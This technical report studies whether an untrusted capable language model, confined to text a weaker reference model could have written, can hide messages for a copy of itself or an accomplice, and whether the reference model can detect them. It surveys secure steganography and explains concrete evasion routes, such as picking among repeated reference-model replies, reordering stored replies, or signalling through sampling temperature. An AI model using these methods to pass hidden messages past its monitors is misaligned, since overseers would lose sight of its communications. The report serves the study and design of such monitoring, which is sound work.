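# Detecting a capable model that imitates a weaker model's output distribution

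## Hiding a message in text that should look like a smaller model's

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that only the intended recipient suspects it is there, whereas encryption hides only the message's content. Language models have made text an unusually good carrier because they assign an explicit probability to every possible next word, and the mathematics of hiding messages uses such probabilities.

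Suppose an organisation runs a strong language model that it does not fully trust (the capable model) and also has a smaller, weaker model that it understands much better (the reference model). It lets the capable model emit only text that the reference model could plausibly have written. Can the capable model still pass messages in such text, to a copy of itself or to a human accomplice? And can the reference model, which can compute the probability it assigns to any text, be used to detect them?

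Several published proposals come close to this arrangement. *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*, a 2024 paper, combines an untrusted large model with a benign small one and aims to keep the output within a fixed number of bits of the small model's, to keep out copyrighted, poisoned or private material. A forum post, *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, proposes running a possibly harmful model beside a known-harmless one and capping how far the combined token probabilities may stray from the harmless model's. Its author concedes that the bound on catastrophe is weak. A comment under the post explains that if the harmless model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing something terrible, the penalty for doing it is only the logarithm of a trillion, about 40 bits, which the cap for a long text can easily allow.

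*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) starts from the problem of steganography and argues that a response should count as safe only if several models could have generated it. Its algorithm takes k models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. It draws a candidate from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest probabilities that the k models give it, divided by the mean of all k. After R rejected candidates it abstains. The risk of any given kind of bad output is then at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and a single response leaks at most log₂(R+1) bits about a secret. Even with R = 1, the response can leak up to one bit, which can matter, as in the forum post's example of a doctor who asks which of two drugs to give. Leakage also accumulates over repeated calls.

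Consensus sampling requires the models to overlap, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even benign language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap may shrink exponentially as texts get longer. Their own trial, which they call a sanity check, used images and avoided that difficulty. One of the three image sources hid a fictitious 20-digit card number, and the matching decoder recovered the number from all 150 of that source's images. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image from that source; it abstained on 37 per cent of prompts at R = 1 and on none at R = 4. But the hiding source, with its key fixed, gave probability one to its own image and zero to every other, which made it about as easy to outvote as possible.

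Consensus sampling and the forum proposal both assume that whoever runs them can read the capable model's own probabilities. When a model is hiding a particular message under a particular key, its probabilities are lopsided, and anyone who can read them has a good chance of spotting this. An observer who has only the finished text must average over all the keys and messages she does not know, and the lopsidedness can vanish in the average. The checker considered here has the text and the reference model, but not the capable model's probabilities.

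### From a context to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes the few steps of text generation that matter for hiding messages. The model takes the context (the prompt and any text that already follows it) and computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. A random draw from those probabilities picks the next token, which is added to the context, and the process repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text, so a model can also compute the probability of text it did not write.

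Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the context is "Tomorrow will be". The reference model gives "sunny" a logit of 0.69 and the other two tokens a logit of 0. The exponentials are 2, 1 and 1, so the reference model's distribution, P, has probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter. The capable model's distribution, Q, gives "sunny" a probability of three quarters.

| Token | P (reference model) | Surprisal under P | Q (capable model's text) |
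|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 1/2 | 1 bit | 3/4 |
| cloudy | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/8 |
| wet | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/8 |

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that appeared. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Entropy is the average surprisal of tokens drawn from a distribution. It is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits for P and about 1.06 bits for Q. Entropy also limits how much hidden information the text can carry. A token drawn from P can carry at most 1.5 hidden bits on average, and a token that the model was certain to write carries none.

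The KL divergence D(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. It is the average of log(Q/P) over tokens drawn from Q:

D(Q‖P) = ¾·log₂(3/2) + ⅛·log₂(1/2) + ⅛·log₂(1/2) ≈ 0.439 − 0.250 = 0.189 bits.

D(Q‖P) equals zero only if the two distributions are the same. The order matters, and D(P‖Q), which averages over tokens drawn from P, comes to 0.208 bits. If any token has a nonzero probability under Q but zero probability under P, D(Q‖P) is infinite. The imitation gap is D(Q‖P), per token or for a whole text, when P is the reference model's distribution and Q is the distribution of the capable model's text as it appears to someone with neither the key nor the message.

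Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the event is "sunny", with probability ¾ under Q and ½ under P, so the total variation is ¼. An observer who raises the alarm whenever she sees "sunny" will do so on 75 per cent of the capable model's tokens and 50 per cent of the reference model's. Her detection advantage is the difference, 25 percentage points, and no other test on a single token can do better. In consensus sampling with just these two models, assuming that one of them is safe, each candidate survives with probability one minus the total variation, here ¾.

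"Could plausibly have written" can be read in two ways. Applied to each token separately, the condition is very weak. "Cloudy" and "wet" are both plausible under P, so a capable model could write "cloudy" for a 0 and "wet" for a 1, and no single token would look odd. But twenty tokens in a row without a "sunny" would look odd, because the reference model produces such a run about once in a million tries. The comment under the forum post suggests confining the unknown model to the most likely 98 per cent of the harmless model's actions. That rule has the same gap, because "cloudy" and "wet" both pass it every time. The stricter reading requires that the texts, taken together, occur about as often as the reference model would have written them. Steganography has a long literature on how to do this.

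### The prisoners' problem and two definitions of security

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons described the problem using two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape but can communicate only through a channel that a warden reads. If the warden detects a code or an encrypted message, both go to solitary confinement. They therefore need to hide the plan in letters that look like ones prisoners would write.

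A stegosystem is a pair of procedures, one that hides a message in an innocent-looking text, called the stegotext, and one that recovers it. The two sides usually share a secret key. The stegotext must resemble innocent texts, whose distribution is called the cover distribution. Theorists assume that the observer, called the warden, has full knowledge of the procedures and the cover distribution but doesn't know the key.

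In the setting above, the capable model is Alice, whoever holds the key is Bob, and the cover distribution is P. Unlike an ordinary warden, who has to guess what innocent letters look like, the checker has the smaller model and can compute the probability of any text under it, while Alice may have to guess what P looks like.

Christian Cachin gave the first of the two standard definitions in 1998, using the KL divergence between the cover distribution and the distribution of stegotexts. A stegosystem is ε-secure if D(cover‖stegotext) is at most ε, and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. In this report's notation, the divergence is D(P‖Q), which is the imitation gap with its arguments swapped. Both are zero when the distributions match, but they can differ otherwise, as the values 0.208 and 0.189 in the weather example show. Cachin's measure also limits how well any test can separate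 the two kinds of text. Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* builds on the condition for perfect security, under which stegotext has exactly the distribution of covertext and no statistical test can reliably detect the message.

The second definition comes from Hopper, von Ahn and Langford's *Provably Secure Steganography* (2009, first version 2002). They objected that earlier work modelled innocent communication too crudely. For instance, Cachin's provably secure construction depended on all orderings of the innocent texts being equally likely, which is not true of real conversation. Hopper and his colleagues replaced the single distribution with a channel, a distribution over whole sequences in which each new item depends on the history so far. A language model is a channel in this sense, with the context as the history and the token as the next item.

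Security then takes the form of a game. The observer gets access to a sealed box. The box contains either the stegosystem, running with a random key, or a plain sampler that returns innocent text of the same length. She may query the box repeatedly, choosing the histories and even the messages to hide, and at the end she guesses which it is. Her advantage is

| Pr[she guesses "stego" given the stegosystem] − Pr[she guesses "stego" given the sampler] |,

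and a stegosystem is secure if no efficient observer gets more than a negligible advantage. Hopper and colleagues also let her look up the probability of any innocent text, which is just the facility that a reference model provides.

Cachin's definition protects against observers with unlimited computing power, while the game's covers only observers who must finish in reasonable time. That limit makes short, reusable keys possible, because an observer with unlimited time could try every key until one decoded to the message she had chosen. Under the game's definition, Hopper and colleagues show that for any channel that has enough randomness and does not itself help to break the cryptography, secure steganography is possible if and only if one-way functions exist and the sender can draw samples from the channel. Most cryptography already assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute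 and hard to invert.

### Two families of construction

Hopper and colleagues' own method, rejection sampling, is simple for the sender. The shared key fixes a function that assigns a bit to every possible text, and the bits look random to anyone without the key. To send a bit, Alice draws an innocent text from the cover and sends it if its assigned bit is the one she wants. Otherwise, she draws a second text and sends that, whatever its bit.

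This leaves the distribution unchanged. Because the assigned bits are independent of how likely the texts are, Alice sends the first draw half the time, which contributes ½·P(t) to the probability that she sends any given text t. She sends the second draw the other half of the time, which contributes another ½·P(t), so the total is P(t). Bob still reads the bit correctly more often than chance because Alice had a second try. His probability of reading it correctly is ½ plus a quarter of the probability that two draws differ. In the weather example, two draws differ five times in eight, so he is right with probability about 0.66. Repeating the bit and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

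Alice never needed to know a probability. Hopper and colleagues note that the samples could come from a person, or from a camera pointed at a complicated scene. The method is slow because the expected number of draws doubles with each additional bit hidden in a block, and they prove that no scheme of this kind that works for every channel can do substantially better. It also depends entirely on the quality of the samples. "Our security proofs only hold under the assumption that the channel oracle is perfect," they write. A human source might fail to make independent draws, for example, and a real warden would exploit that.

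The other family needs the explicit distribution and uses it far more efficiently. Before generative models, it was of almost purely theoretical interest. As Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discop*, people and sensors produced digital data by processes too complex to model, so nobody could write down the probabilities. Language models removed that obstacle because they already compute the probabilities at every step.

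To sample a token from P, software divides the range from 0 to 1 into an interval for each token, such as "sunny" from 0 to ½, "cloudy" from ½ to ¾, and "wet" from ¾ to 1. It then takes a random number in that range and emits the token whose interval contains it. The number can come from any source, provided it is random. A well-encrypted message looks like random bits to anyone without the key, so the sender can use the encrypted message as the random number, and the tokens come out with the same frequencies as in ordinary sampling. Bob, who has the same model and the same intervals, can work backwards from each token to the numbers that could have produced it, and then decrypt the message.

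In the weather example, the sender can write "sunny" when the encrypted message begins with 0, "cloudy" when it begins with 10, and "wet" when it begins with 11. Random bits begin with 0 half the time and with 10 or 11 a quarter of the time each, which matches P exactly. Each token carries 1.5 message bits on average, which equals the entropy of P. This is data compression in reverse, since the sender "decompresses" the encrypted message into text and the receiver compresses the text back into bits.

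The example works because ½ and ¼ are powers of two. ¾ is not, and no single string of fair coin tosses has that probability. Ding and colleagues show that the early compression-based schemes had to change the model's probabilities to values they could represent, which distorted the distribution they were meant to preserve. Their method leaves the probabilities alone and lets the message choose among several shifted copies of the line. The sender and receiver share a stream of pseudorandom numbers. To hide a 0, the sender uses the next number unchanged; to hide a 1, the sender shifts it by a half, wrapping round at 1. A uniformly random number is still uniformly random after the shift, so each token keeps its probability whichever bit the sender hides. When the shifted and unshifted numbers select different tokens, the receiver can tell which one the sender used.

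Yan and colleagues compare six schemes called "provably secure" and find that the later ones leave the distribution at each step unchanged, while two earlier ones, ADG and Meteor, do not. Most recent work has focused on capacity. Large language models' next-token distributions often have little entropy in which to hide a message, so Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, keep a long list of candidate messages from token to token to use as much of that entropy as possible. Their scheme leaves the model unchanged and replaces only the random sampling module.

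### What all perfectly secure schemes have in common

A coupling of two distributions is a table of joint probabilities whose row sums give one distribution and whose column sums give the other. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* that a procedure is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense if and only if it is induced by a coupling of the encrypted message's distribution and the cover's distribution.

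Here is a coupling of one encrypted bit with the reference model's forecast.

| | sunny | cloudy | wet | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bit 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

To hide a bit, the sender picks a token from that bit's row with probability proportional to the entries. An observer who does not know the bit sees tokens with the frequencies in the bottom line, which are P, so she learns nothing. In this form, the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. Every hiding procedure defines such a table, with the message distribution as its row sums, and the procedure is perfectly secure exactly when the column sums equal the cover distribution.

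A perfectly secure procedure can still be useless. The sender could ignore the message and draw from P regardless, which gives the table with ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ in both rows. This is also a perfectly secure coupling, but it conveys nothing about the message. The two tables differ in joint entropy, which is 1.5 bits for the first and 2.5 for the second. The lower the joint entropy, the more a token reveals to the receiver about the message. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that the most efficient perfectly secure procedures are exactly those with a coupling of minimum entropy.

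Finding that minimum exactly is NP-hard, and the number of possible texts is enormous. Sokota, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, therefore couple one token at a time, approximately, in a way that guarantees a true coupling for the whole text. The approximation reduces capacity but not secrecy, since any coupling is secure. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the original coupling scheme sometimes garbles the recovered message and needs heavy computation for vocabularies of realistic size. These problems affect the sender and receiver but don't help the observer.

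The security is "perfect" only if the message bits are truly random, as the table assumes. Encryption with a short key produces bits that only look random to observers with limited computing power. In practice, then, the guarantee is the one in Hopper's game, that anyone who could tell the stegotext from ordinary samples could also break the encryption. This weaker guarantee still doesn't give the reference model, or anyone who runs it, a practical way to detect the message.

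### Secure relative to which model

All of these proofs establish that the stegotext looks like text from the distribution the sender sampled, which in the literature is nearly always that of the model that writes the text. In papers up to 2026, "provably secure" therefore means secure relative to that model. Yan and colleagues report that authors commonly define the cover distribution as the language model that sender and receiver share. In Pang and Bai's definition, which is typical, the observer knows the model and has to distinguish the stegosystem's output from that of the model's ordinary sampler. They also assume that sender and receiver can both read the full next-token distribution for any context, and they leave cases where the two have unequal access out of scope.

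Proving that makes sense for someone evading a censor, who can point to widespread machine-written text as cover. The proof establishes less when the text has to pass for a different model's. If the capable model runs a flawless scheme on its own next-token probabilities, then Q is the distribution of its own ordinary writing. The hidden message leaves the imitation gap unchanged, so text that did not look like the reference model's before still does not. If instead the capable model can sample from the reference model exactly, because it has the weights or can query the model without restriction, then Q equals P, and the reference model has no test that can distinguish the stegotext from its own output.

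An intermediate case is a capable model that has only an estimate of P, perhaps from having read a great deal of the reference model's text. The proof then applies to the estimate, so the guarantee is only as good as the sender's knowledge of the reference model. If the estimate were the Q of the weather example, a perfect scheme would reproduce Q exactly, but every token would still add 0.189 bits to the gap between the text and what the reference model would have written, whether or not the text carried a message.

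## How exactly the reference distribution must be known

A perfect scheme reproduces every error in the sender's estimate of P, so it is nearly true that the capable model must know P exactly before it can hide anything safely. But a distribution can be known in several ways, and the security proofs require only one of them.

### What determines P

The weights of a language model give a distribution over texts only when combined with a history. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, call each unit that the sender transmits a document, which could be a single token or a whole reply. For a language model, the history before the next document starts with the prompt, including any standing instructions that the user never sees, and a different prompt gives a different P. P also depends on the context window, the stretch of preceding text that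 the model can read, because the model can no longer take the start of a long text into account once it has dropped out of the window.

The sampling software then alters the probabilities. It divides every logit by the temperature, T, before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. It may also truncate the distribution, dropping the least likely tokens and rescaling the rest. The table shows the weather forecast at four values of T. The last column gives the imitation gap if the reference model samples at T = 1 and the sender at the value shown.

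| Sender's temperature | sunny | cloudy | wet | Gap per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.021 bits |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.082 bits |
| about 0.39 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.189 bits |

The last row is Q from the weather example. A sender could have the reference model's weights, be wrong only about the sampling temperature, and still leave a gap of 0.189 bits on every such token.

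A sender who is unsure of the reference model's truncation rule does better to truncate too much than too little. Suppose the full distribution also gives "hail" a probability of one in a thousand. If the reference model's software drops "hail" and the sender's does not, a thousand such tokens will contain at least one "hail" with probability 63 per cent. A single "hail" proves that the text did not come from the reference model, so the imitation gap is infinite. If instead the sender drops "hail" and the reference model doesn't, the gap is about 0.0014 bits per token, and the observer's only evidence is the absence of "hail".

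### A sender that forgets part of the history

Older stegosystems often failed because the sender had overlooked a dependence. For a long time, people hid messages in the least significant bits of an image's pixels because those bits looked random. Then Moskowitz, Longdon and Chang showed that these bits correlate strongly with the most significant bits. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich (2006), in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, cite this case and ask how much security a sender loses by ignoring part of the history.

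They start from a stegosystem in von Ahn and Hopper's *Public-Key Steganography*, which is a form of rejection sampling. A function f assigns a bit to every document, and for each encrypted bit, the sender keeps drawing documents until one has the right bit or a fixed number of tries runs out. The function can be public because the encrypted message already looks random. It should split the distribution evenly, and ε limits how far the probability of a 0 may be from one half. In the weather example, the split is exactly even if f assigns 0 to "sunny" and 1 to the other two tokens.

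Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich then replace the perfect sampler with one that sees only the last α documents. They give it the best approximation to the true distribution that such a short memory allows. Three quantities describe what happens, each of them the greatest advantage that any observer can achieve within a given running time:

- I_stego is her advantage in telling the stegotext from genuine text.
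- I_cipher is her advantage in telling the encrypted message from random bits.
- I_sampler is her advantage in telling the forgetful sampler's output from genuine text.

For a text of n documents and an encrypted message of L bits, they prove an upper and a lower bound:

I_stego ≤ I_cipher + n·I_sampler + L·ε

I_stego ≥ I_sampler − I_cipher − n·ε

So the stegosystem's insecurity is at most the sum of the cipher's insecurity, n times the sampler's distinguishability, and a term for the bias of f. It is at least the sampler's distinguishability minus the cipher and bias terms. With a good cipher and an unbiased f, only the term for the sampler's distinguishability remains in each bound.

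The lower bound comes from a short reduction, an argument that turns one successful observer into another. Suppose an observer, A, can tell the forgetful sampler's output from genuine text. A second observer, B, requests a single text, gives it to A and repeats A's answer. Von Ahn and Hopper's original security proof shows that the stegotext looks like the output of whatever sampler the sender used. A therefore reacts to the stegotext much as it would to the forgetful sampler's plain output, and B has A's advantage, less the small amount by which the two reactions can differ. B detects the sender's poor imitation of genuine text rather than the hidden message, so it would have raised the same alarm at sampler output that carried no message.

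The two bounds can be far apart. If I_sampler is 0.01 and the text has 50 documents, the observer's advantage can be anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.5. The factor n arises because Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich define the sampler's error on a genuine text in which only the last document comes from the forgetful sampler, so the error can add up over n documents. In their proof of the lower bound, however, the observer examines whole texts in which every document came from the forgetful sampler, which does not quite match the definition. Measuring the error over whole texts throughout removes both the mismatch and the factor n. The stegotext is then as detectable as the sampler's own output, up to the cipher and bias terms.

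Put this way, the argument does not depend on forgetfulness. A sampler with the wrong temperature, or a capable model's guess at how the reference model writes, passes its error on to the stegotext in the same way. But Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich prove the lower bound only for this one stegosystem. They expect the proof to work for any scheme that relies on drawing samples, but do not claim this because a scheme might somehow use outside information. A capable language model has a great deal of outside information about text and could use it to correct a poor sampler. In that case, the error that matters is the one in the text the model finally emits.

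All three quantities are advantages of an observer with limited time, so they can be small when the KL divergence is large. Under this measure, a difference between Q and P doesn't count if no feasible computation can find it. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich conclude that the scheme is secure if and only if the sampler's distinguishability is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the security parameter k (roughly, the length of the key) grows. A particular reference model has no such parameter, so for it "exactly" means sampling well enough that an observer gains little from the amount of text she will actually see.

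### A distribution on which one omission is fatal

Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich construct a distribution for which a sender cannot safely ignore any history. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. Each document consists of a random number and a signature on that number together with the α numbers before it. A sampler that sees only α − 1 earlier documents has to guess the oldest of those numbers, and the signature then fails the check.

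In this construction, the signatures on the intervening documents might leak the missing number. To prevent this, Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich sign a hash, a compressed value that reveals only one combination of the numbers that went into it.

Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich also give the sender a store of q genuine texts, but these help little. The sender can quote a stored text from its beginning but can't start in the middle, because a new opening would need a new signature. An observer who asks for q + 1 texts and looks for a repeated text or an invalid signature will almost certainly find one, provided that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, a standard assumption in cryptography. They conclude, "A slight error, or a missed correlation, can lead to almost certain detection."

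The sampler in this example ignores only one earlier document, but its output hardly overlaps with genuine text, so the total variation is close to one. If a sampler's whole texts are close to P in total variation, no test can reliably detect it from a single text, because a test's advantage is at most the total variation. The example therefore shows that the amount of history a sender ignores is a poor guide to the size of the resulting divergence. It doesn't show that a tiny divergence is enough to expose the sender.

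Language models don't sign their outputs, but a milder version of the problem could still arise. If the reference model's hidden instructions tell it to end every reply with a reference number from the user's first message, a sender that has never seen those instructions will fail immediately, however well it imitates the model's prose.

### Weights or samples

The strongest form of access is having the reference model's weights. The capable model can then compute every next-token probability, given the prompt and sampling settings, and run one of the efficient schemes that use explicit probabilities.

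The rejection sampling of Hopper and colleagues shows that it is also enough for the sender to draw samples from the reference model for any history, without seeing any probabilities. The receiver needs even less. In the setting Dedić and colleagues study, the receiver has the key and knows roughly how much randomness the source has, but cannot sample from the source.

Their paper shows that a sender who has only samples from the reference distribution needs at least c·2^w draws per document to hide w bits in each one, where c approaches 1/(2e), or about 0.18, as the scheme becomes fully secure and reliable. They also construct a scheme that uses 2^w draws, so the bound is nearly tight. With their scheme, hiding ten bits per document takes about a thousand draws, and hiding twenty takes about a million.

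The number of draws the sender needs grows exponentially with w, because only about one draw in 2^w decodes to the w bits that the sender wants. Dedić and colleagues show that the sender can't safely avoid these draws by inventing a suitable document. They use sources in which only H of S conceivable documents ever occur, and the sender doesn't know which. With probability at least 1 − H/S, an invented document is one that never occurs, and an observer who can recognise such documents will catch the sender.

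This bound applies to a sender who knows nothing about the source except how random it is, and it shows only that some sources require this many samples. Dedić and colleagues note that schemes which use knowledge of the source can be much more efficient. A capable model already predicts English well, so it may need fewer samples from a smaller model than the bound implies.

At low rates the sender needs few draws, averaging two per document to hide one bit, and a document can be as long as the sender likes. Longer documents can also make the hiding more reliable. Dedić and colleagues' scheme has a failure rate of about 2^(w−h) per document, where w is the number of bits hidden in the document and h is the min-entropy, the surprisal of the most likely document. A single weather token has a min-entropy of one bit, too little to hide even one bit reliably. Ten independent tokens treated as one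 document have a min-entropy of ten bits, so the scheme fails to convey its one bit only about once in 512 documents.

A document can even be a complete reply. If a capable model can put the same prompt to the reference model repeatedly, as any user of a chat service can, it can collect several independent replies and send the one whose assigned bits match its message. The reference model then wrote every reply that the capable model sends. Hiding ten bits requires about a thousand draws, but running a small model takes little compute.

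Some services offer an intermediate form of access by accepting a seed, the number that starts the pseudorandom generator behind the model's sampling. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2026) describes a provably secure scheme that requires only this access, not explicit probabilities.

### A stock of past outputs

A capable model might be unable to query the reference model and have only a collection of texts that the reference model has already written. With the signed distribution, it can only quote those texts. However, universal stegosystems are perfectly secure for sources whose probabilities the sender does not know.

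Ryabko and Ryabko's *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems* gives a simple scheme for hiding bits in documents that are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution regardless of the others. The sender takes the documents two at a time. The pair "sunny, wet" is exactly as likely as "wet, sunny", whatever the probability of each word, so the sender can put the pair in alphabetical order to hide a 0 and in reverse order to hide a 1. If the two documents are identical, the sender leaves them unchanged and hides no bit. Since the hidden bits are random, each order still occurs half the time, and the distribution stays exactly the same. John von Neumann had used the same symmetry to get fair coin tosses from a biased coin.

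Two draws from the weather forecast differ five times in eight, so this method hides 5/16 of a bit per token. Rearranging longer blocks hides more bits per token, and the rate approaches the entropy of the source as the blocks grow. The sender can do this without knowing the probabilities.

The tokens in a text depend on one another, and Ryabko and Ryabko called extending the method to such covers perhaps the main open question. Their 2011 paper, *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, extended it to sources with a finite memory, in which each symbol depends only on the k symbols before it. Two blocks are then equally likely if they begin and end with the same k symbols and each string of k + 1 symbols occurs as many times in one block as in the other. The sender lists all the blocks that match the original in this way and sends the one whose position in the list encodes the message.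 The sender needs to know nothing about the source except an upper limit on k.

Ryabko and Ryabko acknowledge that natural-language text often violates the assumption of finite memory. A language model with a fixed context window does satisfy it, in a sense, with k equal to the length of the window. But the window may hold many thousands of tokens. A block has no equally likely rearrangement of this kind unless some string of k tokens occurs in it more than once, and in ordinary text no passage of that length repeats. The list then contains only the original block, so the block can carry no hidden bits. A sender that treats k as small to get a longer list makes the mistake that Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich analysed.

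The independence assumption holds in one case involving language models. Separate replies to the same prompt, at the same settings, are independent draws from one distribution. A sender with a stock of these replies can hide a message in their order. If the replies all differ and go out in blocks of ten, the sender can hide about two bits per reply. But the sender can use each reply only once, since an observer would notice repeats, and the method works only for prompts the stock covers.

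Ryabko and Ryabko prove that a cleverer universal scheme could not handle every source. They construct sources that are almost as random as possible, with at least n − 1 bits of entropy in each block of n symbols. For these sources, any perfectly secure scheme that receives one block at a time and hides a fixed fraction of a bit per symbol needs a program whose length is exponential in n. To replace one block with another without changing the distribution, the scheme must in effect contain a list of a large share of the possible blocks. This result does not apply to a sender who can draw repeatedly from the same history, because the source then supplies the alternatives.

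### An internal estimate

The capable model may have only an estimate of the reference model's distribution, learned in training. If so, by the whole-text version of Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich's argument, its stegotext is as detectable as an innocent text written from the same estimate. The accuracy of such estimates has to be measured experimentally, and the next section discusses it.

The original claim was wrong to require explicit knowledge of P. A sender with access to samples can be perfectly secure without knowing any of the probabilities, and a sender that has estimated the probability of every token can still be detected. The capable model needs to be able to draw from P exactly, for the right prompt and at the right settings, and any error in its draws carries over to the text it emits.

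### How much the observer may know

All these results assume a very well-informed observer. Dedić and colleagues give her a description of the source that the sender lacks. They argue that a sender should not count on the observer's ignorance, because she usually has some idea of what a reasonable email or photograph looks like.

Lískiewicz, Reischuk and Wölfel, in *Security Levels in Steganography*, object that this makes nearly everything look insecure. Under the usual definition, the insecurity of a stegosystem for a family of possible sources is

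max over observers, max over sources, of the observer's advantage.

A scheme therefore counts as insecure if a single observer, tailored to a single source, can detect it. That does not mean that anyone could detect it on the source actually in use. They propose to measure detectability on average instead:

max over observers, of the observer's average advantage over a randomly chosen source.

Here the observer has to settle on her method before she learns which source she faces, though she may draw samples from it.

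The change makes a large difference. Lískiewicz and colleagues take a family of sources on which, by Dedić and colleagues' lower bound, no efficient and reliable stegosystem can be secure. For this family, they construct an efficient and reliable stegosystem that is hard to detect on average. The sender and receiver pick a source from the family at random, as part of their secret key, and write as if it were the real one. Their pick is almost certainly wrong, but an observer who has only samples cannot tell the two apart either. Lískiewicz and colleagues prove that, apart from small terms for the cipher and some allowance for running time, detecting this scheme is exactly as hard as telling two random members of the family apart.

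Beneš and Böhme, in *Kerckhoffs in Prison*, examine the same issue through Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even if everything except the key is public. Taken literally, the rule is too strict for hiding messages in photographs, because an observer who has the original can compare it with the altered copy. Researchers usually compromise by keeping the original secret but letting the observer know its source, such as the camera and its settings. Real observers often know less, and a detector trained on images from the wrong source performs worse. Beneš and Böhme cite this as a reason not to apply the principle blindly when designing experiments.

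These objections are strong when the cover is human writing or photography, for which nobody has the true distribution, but much weaker when the cover is a language model's output and the observer is that same model. Beneš and Böhme treat text that a model generates from scratch as a separate case. There is no original to keep secret, so the literal and the compromise versions of the principle coincide, and the observer may know the model's weights and parameters. The reference model can compute the probability of any text it receives, so it doesn't have to learn P from samples. It would easily detect Lískiewicz and colleagues' scheme, because their sender often writes documents that the real source never produces, and an observer who can look up probabilities spots those immediately.

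Part of the objection still holds, because the reference model can compute P only if it is given the prompt and the sampling settings. Without them, the text could have come from any of a family of distributions, one for each prompt and setting, much as in Lískiewicz and colleagues' analysis. Suppose the rules allow any temperature between 0.3 and 1. The Q of the weather example then counts as the reference model's own distribution at a temperature of 0.39, and the gap of 0.189 bits per token is no longer evidence. The capable model could even use the temperature as a signal, writing a text at a low temperature for a 0 and at a high temperature for a 1. A receiver with the reference model could tell them apart if the texts were long enough. To prevent this, whoever sets up the check has to fix the prompt and the settings before the capable model writes anything.

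## Whether a capable model can reproduce a weaker model's distribution

A capable model that has neither the reference model's weights nor a way to query it must rely on its own estimate of P. One reason to expect a good estimate is that stronger models predict text better than weaker ones, and the weaker model's output is text. The stronger model should therefore be able to predict, token by token, what the weaker one would write, and could then imitate it by sampling from those predictions.

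This argument depends on three premises. The capable model must be able to represent P, meaning that some setting of its weights would produce the reference model's probabilities. It must have learned P, meaning that training has brought its weights to such a setting. It must also be able to sample from the distribution it has learned.

A network with more and wider layers than the reference model can in principle carry out the reference model's computation in one part and leave the rest idle. But very few settings of its weights do this, and training is not guaranteed to find one.

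### What skill reveals about one particular weak model

As a model gets better at prediction, its distribution moves closer to that of its training text, which is mostly human writing, and not to P. If the capable model's text had exactly the distribution of human text, the imitation gap would be the average surprisal of human text under the reference model minus the entropy of human text. This difference measures how far the reference model falls short as a predictor, so the capable model can close the gap only by reproducing the reference model's errors. In the weather example, if it is sunny three days in four, a perfect forecaster's distribution is Q, and the gap is 0.189 bits per token.

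To imitate a weaker model, the capable model also has to write less predictably. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) notes that after ordinary training a language model's entropy matches its average surprisal on the training text, so larger models have lower entropy.

The main objection to the argument from capability is that a weak model can be wrong in many ways. Two models of the same size and average score can differ in their training data, the order in which they saw it, and their random initial weights, all of which affect their probabilities. A capable model cannot work out a particular model's mistakes from skill at language alone, but it can learn about them from that model's outputs. For example, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares small networks that learned from a larger network's outputs with identical networks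 that learned without them. The networks classified jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in particle physics experiments. In all 30 pairings, the network that had learned from the larger network's outputs repeated more of the larger network's particular mistakes.

A defender of the argument can reply that language models learn to predict many different writers and infer from the context which one they are reading. After a few pages of the reference model's text, a strong model should continue in the same manner. Some simple mathematics supports this. Suppose the capable model's predictions are a weighted average over possible writers, and the reference model is one of them, with weight w. Then Q(x) is at least w·P(x) for every text x, so

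D(P‖Q) ≤ log₂(1/w)

for the whole text, however long it is. If w is one in a billion, the total is at most 30 bits, and the average per token shrinks towards zero as the text grows. (The bound does not cover the imitation gap, D(Q‖P), because such a Q would sometimes write like one of the other writers.)

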